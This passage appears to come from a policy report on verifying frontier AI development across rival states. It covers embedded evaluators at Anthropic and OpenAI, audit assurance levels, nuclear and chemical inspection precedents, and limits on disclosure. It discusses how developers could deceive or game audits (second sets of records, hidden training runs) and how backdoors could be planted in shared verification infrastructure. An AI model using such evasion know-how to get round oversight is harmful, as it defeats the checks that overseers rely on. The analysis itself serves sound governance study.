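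| Who can end the work? | Anthropic, because no law obliges it to continue | OpenAI, because a longer assessment in 2027 needs its agreement |

The two arrangements differ most in access and publication. They are alike in appointment and dismissal, where a foreign government would find both weakest.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. A bank inspector works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the inspector. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Several American states have begun to license or register evaluators, but a regulator abroad would not have to accept a Californian licence.

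Critics also doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce accepts that its access is not "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that limits on its access might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

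### A finding without its evidence

METR published two reports on Anthropic in November. The assessment behind them began before the embedded scheme and drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

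METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic set for the risk that AI would take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When a verifier publicly disagrees with the company that gave it access, outsiders have some evidence that it is independent.

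In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss.

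Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a serious argument, and it applies most strongly to rivals. A Chinese ministry would have more reason than most readers to want the evidence, but it is also one of the readers Anthropic would have most reason to withhold it from. The ministry would have to take the word of METR, an American organisation that Anthropic chose.

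### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

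The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Either way, it matters who can dismiss the verifier's sources as well as who can dismiss the verifier, because an evaluator with a secure contract will still learn little from employees who fear for their jobs.

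OpenAI's later terms restrict these conversations further. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, and it must be involved before the evaluators have a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Such a disclosure at least shows a relying party where information is missing, although it does not supply that information.

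### Paying the verifier

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. AI companies do give it free computing and access to unreleased models, and METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A foreign government would also want to know who the donors are.

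Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to pay AI assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between about $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, so that none depended on a single company for its income. Assessors would switch to assessing another company after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

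The fund would change who appoints and pays the evaluators, but the companies would still grant them access. The fund would also look less independent to observers abroad. If American companies supplied the money and an American non-profit spent it, officials in Beijing might regard the companies, the non-profit and the evaluators as a single party.

### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels for AI audits. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more time and non-public information, and they also examine how the company works as a whole. Audits at levels 3 and 4 are meant to rule out deliberate deception by the company. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meant to support agreements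 between states. At this level, auditors check continuously and have to withstand an audited party with both the motive and the means to deceive them.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 and the short pilots at OpenAI look closer to level 1, but neither comes near treaty grade. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR wrote that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

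An embedded evaluator needs more than extra time on site to move up the scale, because a company that wanted to mislead the evaluator could keep a second set of records or train a model elsewhere. Against such a company, the evaluator would need the same vetted equipment and random sampling that rival states need, and the right to choose where to look. Governments have negotiated such rights for nuclear weapons and materials, and have divided the inspection work in several ways.

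| Arrangement | Who collects the evidence | Who draws the conclusion | Who may contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START inspections | Inspectors from the other country | Each government for itself | The inspected government |
| ABACC | Inspectors from each country, working in the other for a joint agency | The joint agency | Either government, or the IAEA from its own measurements |
| IAEA | International civil servants | The agency's staff on technical findings, its member states on compliance | The inspected state, or any other state with its own evidence |
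| Test-ban data centre | Monitoring stations around the world | Each state for itself | Any participating state, using the same data |

### Inspectors from the other side

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) let the United States and Russia inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. The last, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspecting side chose the base and announced its visit at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Both sides signed a factual report, and each government decided for itself whether the other was complying.

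On the five questions, inspectors sent by the relying party are as independent of the prover as inspectors can be. The relying party appoints them, pays them, can recall them, and can accept their findings without anyone else's permission. The weakness is that their access depends entirely on the host's continued consent. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in August 2022, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The United States declared Russia non-compliant the following January. A joint commission could discuss such disputes, but neither country could outvote the other. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

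Reciprocal inspection suits two rivals with similar things to hide, since each can respond to a refused inspection by refusing one itself. The United States and China could adopt it for declared data centres, though, as with other inspections, the inspectors may also be spies. But other countries would put little trust in the results, even though a dangerous model could also harm their companies and citizens.

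### A joint agency of two rivals

Argentina and Brazil both built secret uranium enrichment plants under military rule. After civilian governments took over, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspectors normally work for their national authorities and report to ABACC when it sends them out. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency. If either country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or leave it.

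Each country's experts learn how the other's plants work, which is hard to do by exchanging documents. The inspectors also have a motive to be thorough, because their own country would be the first to suffer from a secret programme across the border. However, relations had already improved when two elected governments that wanted to end an expensive rivalry created ABACC. The agency probably helped to keep the peace between them, but its inspectors did not bring hostile states together.

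The arrangement also left other countries worried that Brazil and Argentina might one day collude. In December 1991 the two governments therefore signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which brought in international inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology, agreed in 2011 to temporarily accept a regional arrangement of this kind in place of a stricter inspection agreement with the IAEA. Outsiders thus placed some trust in the joint agency, but only when international inspectors were also involved.

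### How the IAEA uses other inspectors' work

The IAEA's dealings with Euratom are the closest precedent for one verifier using another's results. Euratom began inspecting civilian nuclear plants in Western Europe around 1960. During negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that decade, Euratom's members saw no reason to admit a second set of inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that a group of allies would be inspecting itself. The compromise let states sign inspection agreements with the IAEA as a group. Euratom kept its own inspection system, and the IAEA gained the right to verify Euratom's findings.

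The 1973 agreement requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings to establish that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, but its verification has to include independent measurements and observations. The two inspectorates visit plants at the same time. IAEA staff are supposed to watch Euratom's inspectors where that is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They may do their own checks if this is essential and urgent and they could not otherwise meet those purposes.

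As a result, two teams did much the same job. In 1992 the organisations agreed on a "new partnership approach" to reduce the duplication. They would share instruments, laboratories and training, and where possible one inspector would do a task that two had done before. Each organisation would still have to be able to reach its own conclusion.

Inspectorates that share equipment need to keep their conclusions independent. Suppose the IAEA and Euratom rely on one camera to monitor a pool of spent fuel. If only Euratom could open the camera and read its memory, the IAEA would have to take Euratom's word for what the camera recorded. The IAEA therefore has to authenticate shared instruments itself and receive data it can confirm nobody has altered. It can then save the cost of a second camera and still draw its own conclusions about the pool.

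The IAEA works with ABACC on similar principles. Their agreement calls on both to coordinate, avoid needless duplication and work jointly where they can, but each must still reach its own conclusions. They share instruments and often inspect together.

The approach could save much of the labour in checking AI. Suppose one country's institute re-runs 3,200 records from a data centre and reports that all are correct. A second institute could repeat 60 of those checks, picked at random after the first had committed to its results. If 5 per cent of the first institute's answers were false, the second would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one, for less than 2 per cent of the work. If only one answer were false, the second institute would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The IAEA keeps the right to check more when it is suspicious, because a dishonest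 partner could work out how little it risked if the share checked were always small.

The IAEA cooperates with Euratom but does not simply accept its findings, even though Euratom has a long record, strong legal powers and the backing of the European Union's courts. AI institutes on opposite sides of a political divide have no such history with each other. Asking Washington to accept a Chinese institute's test result as final, or Beijing to accept an American one's, would go further than the IAEA has gone with Euratom.

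### Who can overrule an international inspectorate

The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, paid from contributions that member states owe under an agreed scale. A state cannot pick its inspectors, but it can reject individuals. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The agency protested, but its other inspectors had to carry on without them.

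Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency report their findings to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. In November 2003 the staff reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and referred the case in February 2006. Much of the 27 months between the report and the referral was spent on diplomacy, which some governments preferred to a confrontation. A leading AI model is usually overtaken in less time than that.

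Governments can also ignore the findings. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The inspectors had access, expertise and a correct answer, but the United States, the most powerful relying party, had already made up its mind. The case strongly supports sceptics who say that accepting a finding is a political choice.

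### Shared data and separate judgments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 leaves the final judgment on what a detected event was to the participating states rather than to a central body. Its planned monitoring network has 337 stations and laboratories to detect underground shocks, sound waves in the air and oceans, and traces of radioactivity. Host countries run many of the stations, and digital signatures show whether anyone has altered the data on the way. The International Data Centre in Vienna processes the data and sends participating states both the raw measurements and its own analysis.

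Seismologists have already used open data to correct a government. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a seismic shock came from a Russian nuclear test at the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used recordings from several countries to place the shock under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and concluded that it was an earthquake. The US government later accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

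A state that receives the raw data can disagree with the centre and explain why. The centre does not issue conclusions, so a government cannot veto one it finds awkward. The weakness is that states may interpret the same signal differently. The treaty provides for an on-site inspection in such cases if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve, but it is not in force. The United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it. Most of the network operates anyway, which shows that states can start collecting data together before they agree on how to act on it.

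Seismic waves cross borders and reveal no trade secrets, so a data centre in Vienna can share recordings of them with governments around the world. Records of AI training contain many trade secrets and could not be shared this way. States could more easily share hashes of the records. If a network gateway sent the same stream of hashes to several governments, each could choose which records to challenge and see whether the secured cluster confirmed them. Each government would draw its own conclusion, but all would depend on the same gateway and cluster.

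### The case for a new body, and the objections

At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries called for an international body. The signatories of their statement included the computer scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. They asked each country to set up its own AI safety authority and register advanced models. The international body would bring these authorities together and make sure that states adopted minimum precautions. In time it could set standards for verification, and states might give market access only to countries that complied. National authorities would do most of the checking, much as Euratom does, so the proposal does not go as far as an inspectorate with its own staff in foreign data centres.

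The main argument for a standing body is that no existing verifier has a mandate from both Washington and Beijing. Evaluators embedded at American companies do not have one, and they have no counterpart in China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give an outside evaluator no continuing role inside a laboratory. If China needs a new inspection role anyway, the two governments could design it for both countries. A permanent staff would also gain experience with each generation of models and would not have to negotiate access again after every incident.

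Capture is the most familiar objection. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for them, and an international body would recruit from the same small group of experts. The states that fund it could also influence it. Cooling-off periods for assessors and fixed contributions from states would reduce the danger. Mixed teams might do more, since an American and a Chinese inspector who sign the same report are unlikely to serve the same interest.

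Staffing may be harder to solve. METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees, has placed six people at Anthropic. An inspectorate that did the same at ten companies, and kept as many people again for rotation, would need 120 specialists before it inspected any undeclared sites. Few people have the skills, AI companies can pay them more than any public body can, and both governments would want to vet each person who entered a sensitive building.

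A veto can end a verification body even when it is working. From 2015, a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council in late 2017. No country has a veto in the OPCW, and its member states voted the following June to let its own staff assign blame. An AI body whose mandate had to be renewed by unanimous consent would be at similar risk the first time it found against a powerful member. If it decided by majority vote, the United States and China might not join.

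New institutions are also slow to set up, and negotiations on a full inspectorate could last through several generations of models. Amodei paired his call for slower AI development with proposals to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead, and Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any such plan along with its safety benefits.

These objections apply mainly to a body that issues binding findings. They are weaker against a small joint technical staff that authenticates shared equipment, draws the random samples and gives both governments the same results. Neither government would have to accept the other's conclusion, and data collection could continue during a dispute over one case. Such a staff could begin with a single data centre in each country, if both governments could agree on what its inspectors may see.

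## What an inspection gives away

An inspector who enters a data centre to count AI chips also sees how the owner has connected and cooled them, which rooms have extra guards and how many racks stand idle. A rival could use that knowledge to copy the design or choose targets in a war. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even when it has complied with an agreement, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

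### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this problem as the main obstacle to limiting arms. Two rivals in an arms race spend heavily, so an agreement to stop could leave both better off. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely reach one, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman's explanation has three premises:

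1. A state will accept limits only if it expects to catch a cheating rival soon enough to respond.
2. Access that exposes cheating can also expose weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit.
3. For some arms, access thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other too vulnerable.

In their formal model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a secret programme in a given period, λ the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k its cost. G is what a cheat gains by succeeding, compared with what it gets if caught, and S is the total value that the agreement saves the two sides. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the agreement can deter cheating if

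(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, either because its new weapons become known or because monitoring catches it first. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, τ must be at least 0.22. If G doubles to 80, τ must be at least 0.67.

There is also a maximum level of access, above which the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm its rival than to keep the agreement. Suppose this maximum is τ = 0.5. Then any level of monitoring between 0.22 and 0.5 can support an agreement when G is 40, but no level can when G is 80.

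In the model, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. That result assumes that enough access would reveal any violation, which is doubtful here because a state can copy a finished AI model onto a few disks and hide them almost anywhere.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office hid weapons work and also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence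 of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. American inspectors monitored one Soviet factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

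Much of this evidence comes from private papers and recordings, where leaders had less reason to invent excuses. But Soviet leaders dropped their objections in the mid-1980s partly because they had concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. A government's view of the danger can change while its secrets stay the same, which gives some support to the view that accepting inspections is a political choice. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead rivals to accept intensive verification.

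The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. That figure fits the theory but does not prove it, since some of those weapons may have been easy to watch from outside.

### Where AI data centres fit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspecting some technologies gives away more than inspecting others. Inspectors need more access when a technology has low *distinguishability*, meaning that its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. That access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology has high *integration*, meaning that it is widely used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The paper applies both measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

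| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later satellites: almost no agreements |

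They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", where the only agreement they found was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall there too, because military and civilian systems will look alike until someone examines their inner workings, and because both armies and companies will use AI for many purposes. This is a forecast, since their data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is also pessimistic, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not suit it.

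Permitted and banned uses are easier to tell apart for large data centres than for AI software, but how much easier depends on what the agreement covers. Satellites can find a building that draws hundreds of megawatts, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a weapons system or a shopping assistant. If an agreement banned only military training, inspectors would have to examine the models. If it covered every training run above a certain size, they would not need to know what each run was for.

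Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell army lorries from civilian ones. A ban would have been easy to check but might have cost the economy too much. Banning all large training runs could be expensive for the same reason, while a duty to declare them would cost far less.

A broader rule does not reduce integration, because one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Under a rule based on size, a large training centre therefore falls in the same part of the table as warships and aircraft, for which past agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. Small, scattered data centres are closer to the dead zone, and so is any rule about military purpose.

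Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. An agreement might ban AI-run attacks on power grids, for example. Outsiders could observe a violation without inspecting anyone's computers, but only after the attack had done its damage.

### What the records could reveal

An AI agreement would probably rely more on records than on inspectors walking through buildings. Even dull records can be informative to a rival.

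| Record | What the verifier wants to know | What it could reveal about a company | What it could reveal about a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Total computing capacity | The largest model it could train next, and its suppliers | How fast it could mobilise computing, and which sites to attack |
| Power use | Whether the declared work accounts for the energy | When training starts and stops, and how efficient the equipment is | Weaknesses in the electricity supply |
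| Network traffic | Whether chips worked together and where results went | How it divides a model among chips, and how many customers it has | Which facilities support military or intelligence work |
| Evaluation logs | Whether a score is genuine | Unreleased abilities and gaps in its safeguards | Which threats worry its experts, and what they know about them |

Evaluation logs may be especially sensitive, because a log of a biological weapons test can contain hazardous knowledge. Chip counts reveal less if satellite images and company announcements have already disclosed most of the figures. The harm from disclosure depends on what the rival does not already know, so an inspected party may lose little by confirming what foreign intelligence has already established.

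Daley warns that a rival could learn more from compliance data by comparing it with satellite images, hiring, scientific publications and supply-chain movements. A power reading that means little alone might then show which of several planned models a company had begun to train.

### Separating the finding from other secrets

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes that monitoring tools should offer *demonstrable control*. A tool should collect only the agreed information, and the inspected state should be able to confirm this. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, is an example. Its sensors have agreed resolutions, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical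 Rivals Cooperate?*

Daley's article, published by War on the Rocks in August 2026, extends this idea to a whole verification system. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Inspectors must be able to learn whether a state has complied without learning anything else, a requirement he calls *filterability*. The inspected party must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state.

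He also argues that better analysis extracts more from the same data. A government has to consider what its rival can infer today and what it may later infer by using future AI systems on stored records. If the government releases less because it fears such inferences, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

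How serious this is depends on the format of the data. If the prover releases only a monthly report marked "pass" or "fail", each report carries at most one bit of information, or 12 bits a year. If everyone expects a fail 1 per cent of the time, a report carries about 0.08 bits on average, or roughly one bit a year. No future AI system can extract more than this from the reports themselves, though a "pass" might settle a question that other intelligence had left open.

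The limit being tested must stay fixed. If the verifier could choose a new limit for each test, ten answers about the same total would narrow the range of possible totals to about a thousandth of its original size. As with an information barrier, the relying party has to trust whatever produced the "pass".

Hourly totals of chip use are much more revealing. If each total is rounded to the nearest 1 per cent of capacity, it has 101 possible values and carries up to 6.7 bits, so the 8,760 totals in a year can carry up to about 58,000 bits. The true figure would be lower because one hour usually resembles the next, but it would still far exceed 12 bits.

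Suppose use of a centre with 100,000 chips normally rises and falls with the working day, but then stays at 95 per cent for 29 days. An analyst could guess that the owner was training a model, estimate the run at about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and expect a new product within months. Short dips might show how often equipment failed. If the steady load began just after a border clash, the analyst might learn how quickly the state could switch civilian computers to military work. Daley's warning about future analysis applies much more strongly here, since old totals may contain patterns that nobody can yet recognise.

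But hourly totals would also help a verifier find a hidden run. One compromise is to keep them in the prover's country and give the verifier only their hashes. Computers that both sides had secured could check the totals and release a monthly result. The verifier might see a particular day's figures only if other evidence raised a specific suspicion. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show a whole system would withstand a state.

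### Managed access

Inspectors will sometimes need to enter a building, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for letting them in without showing them everything. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected state cannot normally refuse, but it can use *managed access*, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

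The state that requested the inspection first proposes a perimeter, and the inspected state can offer an alternative. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the alternative perimeter, the alternative becomes final. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the originally requested perimeter.

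Before the inspectors enter, the hosts may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment with shrouds. They may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present, or use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter. The hosts must make every reasonable effort to show that anything they have hidden is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

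Parts of this would suit a data centre. Hosts could cover the cables between racks while inspectors counted the racks, but this would also hide evidence of whether the chips can work together on a large run. Letting inspectors into randomly chosen rooms would keep most rooms private but could miss a small violation. If four of 40 server halls were running a secret job and inspectors chose eight at random, they would miss all four about 39 per cent of the time.

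The timetable of a challenge inspection would cause more trouble, because chemicals can leave traces for weeks, but an operator can stop a computation and delete its files in minutes. Watching the gates would not help much either, since the operator can send a model out by cable. A challenge inspection of a data centre would therefore be useful mainly for checking records that tamper-resistant equipment had made before the accusation.

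The OPCW, the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, has carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical companies. Vaynman and Volpe describe how these companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets while governments were negotiating the treaty. The inspections show that international inspectors can work regularly in commercially sensitive plants. But in more than 25 years no government requested a challenge inspection, so states have tried those procedures only in exercises. The threat of one may have deterred some violations. Governments may also have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused state would retaliate by demanding one in return.

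National law can weaken the system too. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, so other governments would have to rely on analysis done in the country under suspicion.

### Laws that forbid disclosure

Even when two governments want an inspection, a company or official may break the law by cooperating. Four kinds of law would obstruct the inspection at different steps.

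In the United States and the EU, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that showed its training code to an inspector who had no duty of confidentiality could lose the right to sue people who copied it. A US criminal statute also bars federal officials from disclosing companies' trade secrets unless the law authorises it, so an American agency would need legal authority to forward a developer's secrets to a joint inspectorate. Congress could authorise disclosure to named inspectors, state that this disclosure does not end legal protection, and provide compensation for leaks. The American chemical weapons law is a partial precedent, because it lets companies sue the US government for harm that international inspectors cause.

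Export controls can restrict close inspection of equipment and code. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in California. An inspection can count as a release if it reveals the technology. A Chinese inspector could probably count sealed servers without a licence, but would need one to study controlled design information for an advanced chip. Much joint vetting of verification equipment could also require a licence. Encrypting the files does not always remove this requirement, because the main exemption for encrypted technology does not apply if the sender intentionally stores it in China.

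China's Export Control Law also covers technical data that Chinese citizens or organisations give to foreigners. Each government would need to exempt specified inspectors and the information their task requires. The United States already has a licence exception for certain exports connected with IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections, which could serve as a model.

China's Data Security Law can block the later transfer of records. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body, but a Chinese cloud company would be unwise to send it chip logs without asking for approval. Beijing could resolve this by granting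 standing approval for a defined list of records as part of a treaty it had signed. The law is therefore a greater obstacle to a foreign regulator acting alone, such as one demanding test logs from a Chinese developer.

Personal-data rules mainly affect conversation logs, which may contain users' names or medical questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to leave the EU only on certain grounds, such as an official decision that the destination protects data adequately. The GDPR does not block chip counts, power readings or truly anonymous test results. A binding agreement between public authorities can provide the necessary safeguards, so a treaty could authorise the transfer of logs. Verifiers could often avoid the problem by using invented conversations or examining the logs inside the EU. Since 2025, the United States has restricted Chinese access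 to large sets of sensitive personal data about Americans, with exemptions for official government business and for transfers that federal law or international agreements authorise.

Lawyers could draft all these exemptions fairly easily, but politicians on both sides would still have to let a rival see things they have spent years trying to hide.

### How far privacy technology helps

Optimists reply that computers can check secrets without showing them to people. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a human inspector notices and remembers unrelated details, while programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to apply this idea.

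*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how guarantee processors attached to AI chips could combine their records to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size. The processors would replace a trusted third party. Coe and Vaynman agree that a trusted outside monitor could, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. They add that both states must believe the monitor is impartial and free of spies, a condition the inspectors in Iraq did not meet.

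This reply is persuasive for declared work on commercial models. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence that a narrower measurement can make an inspection acceptable. But Harack himself warns that industry did not design confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, to withstand attacks by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests a data centre that both sides oversee, similar to the jointly secured computers that re-run training steps in proof-of-learning. He expects a complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Petrie and colleagues also say that early versions of their chips may have to compromise on security.

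Harack is more optimistic about enclaves for ordinary safety tests, and writes that the method used in the OpenMined pilot with Anthropic "could be applied at scale today". That pilot ran an old public model on five questions, so it is weak evidence that the method is ready for use at scale.

Even a perfect privacy-preserving test protects an honest prover less after a failed result. If a faulty sensor produces a "fail", the prover has to explain what happened, which may require revealing the records that the system was meant to hide. An agreement should therefore specify in advance what a prover must disclose after a failed test, starting with the least sensitive records.

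Rivals could develop verification tools together before they agree on any limits. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research may suit such cooperation, although either side might plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Even with these tools, someone would have to go inside if satellite images suggested that a state was hiding a data centre.

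## Weighing an uncertain result and settling disputes

Suppose inspectors enter the suspected building and report that it contains no AI chips. The government receiving the report still has to decide how far to believe it. The inspectors may have overlooked a room, or someone may have staged what they saw. The government can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to account for honest error and deception separately and to work out how much its distrust of a source limits what the result can prove.

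### What a pass can prove

Suppose a device checks whether a training run stayed below an agreed size and reports "pass" or "fail". The numbers in this example are illustrative. The device fails 5 per cent of honest provers (false alarms) and passes 10 per cent of cheats (misses). The result reaches the relying party through a *channel*, which includes the device, its maker, the people who run it and the connection that carries the result. Let q be the chance that someone has corrupted the channel so that it always reports a pass.

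An honest prover then gets a pass with probability

a = q + (1 − q) × 0.95,

and a cheat gets one with probability

b = q + (1 − q) × 0.10.

If the relying party initially thinks compliance and cheating equally likely, its belief in compliance after a pass should be a/(a + b). With q = 0.3, a is 0.965 and b is 0.37, so the belief rises from 50 per cent to 0.965/1.335, or about 72 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance of this result if the prover complied | Chance if it cheated | Belief in compliance afterwards |
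|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, q = 0.3 | 96.5% | 37% | 72% |
| One pass from a perfect device, q = 0.3 | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| One pass, q = 0.05 | 95.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
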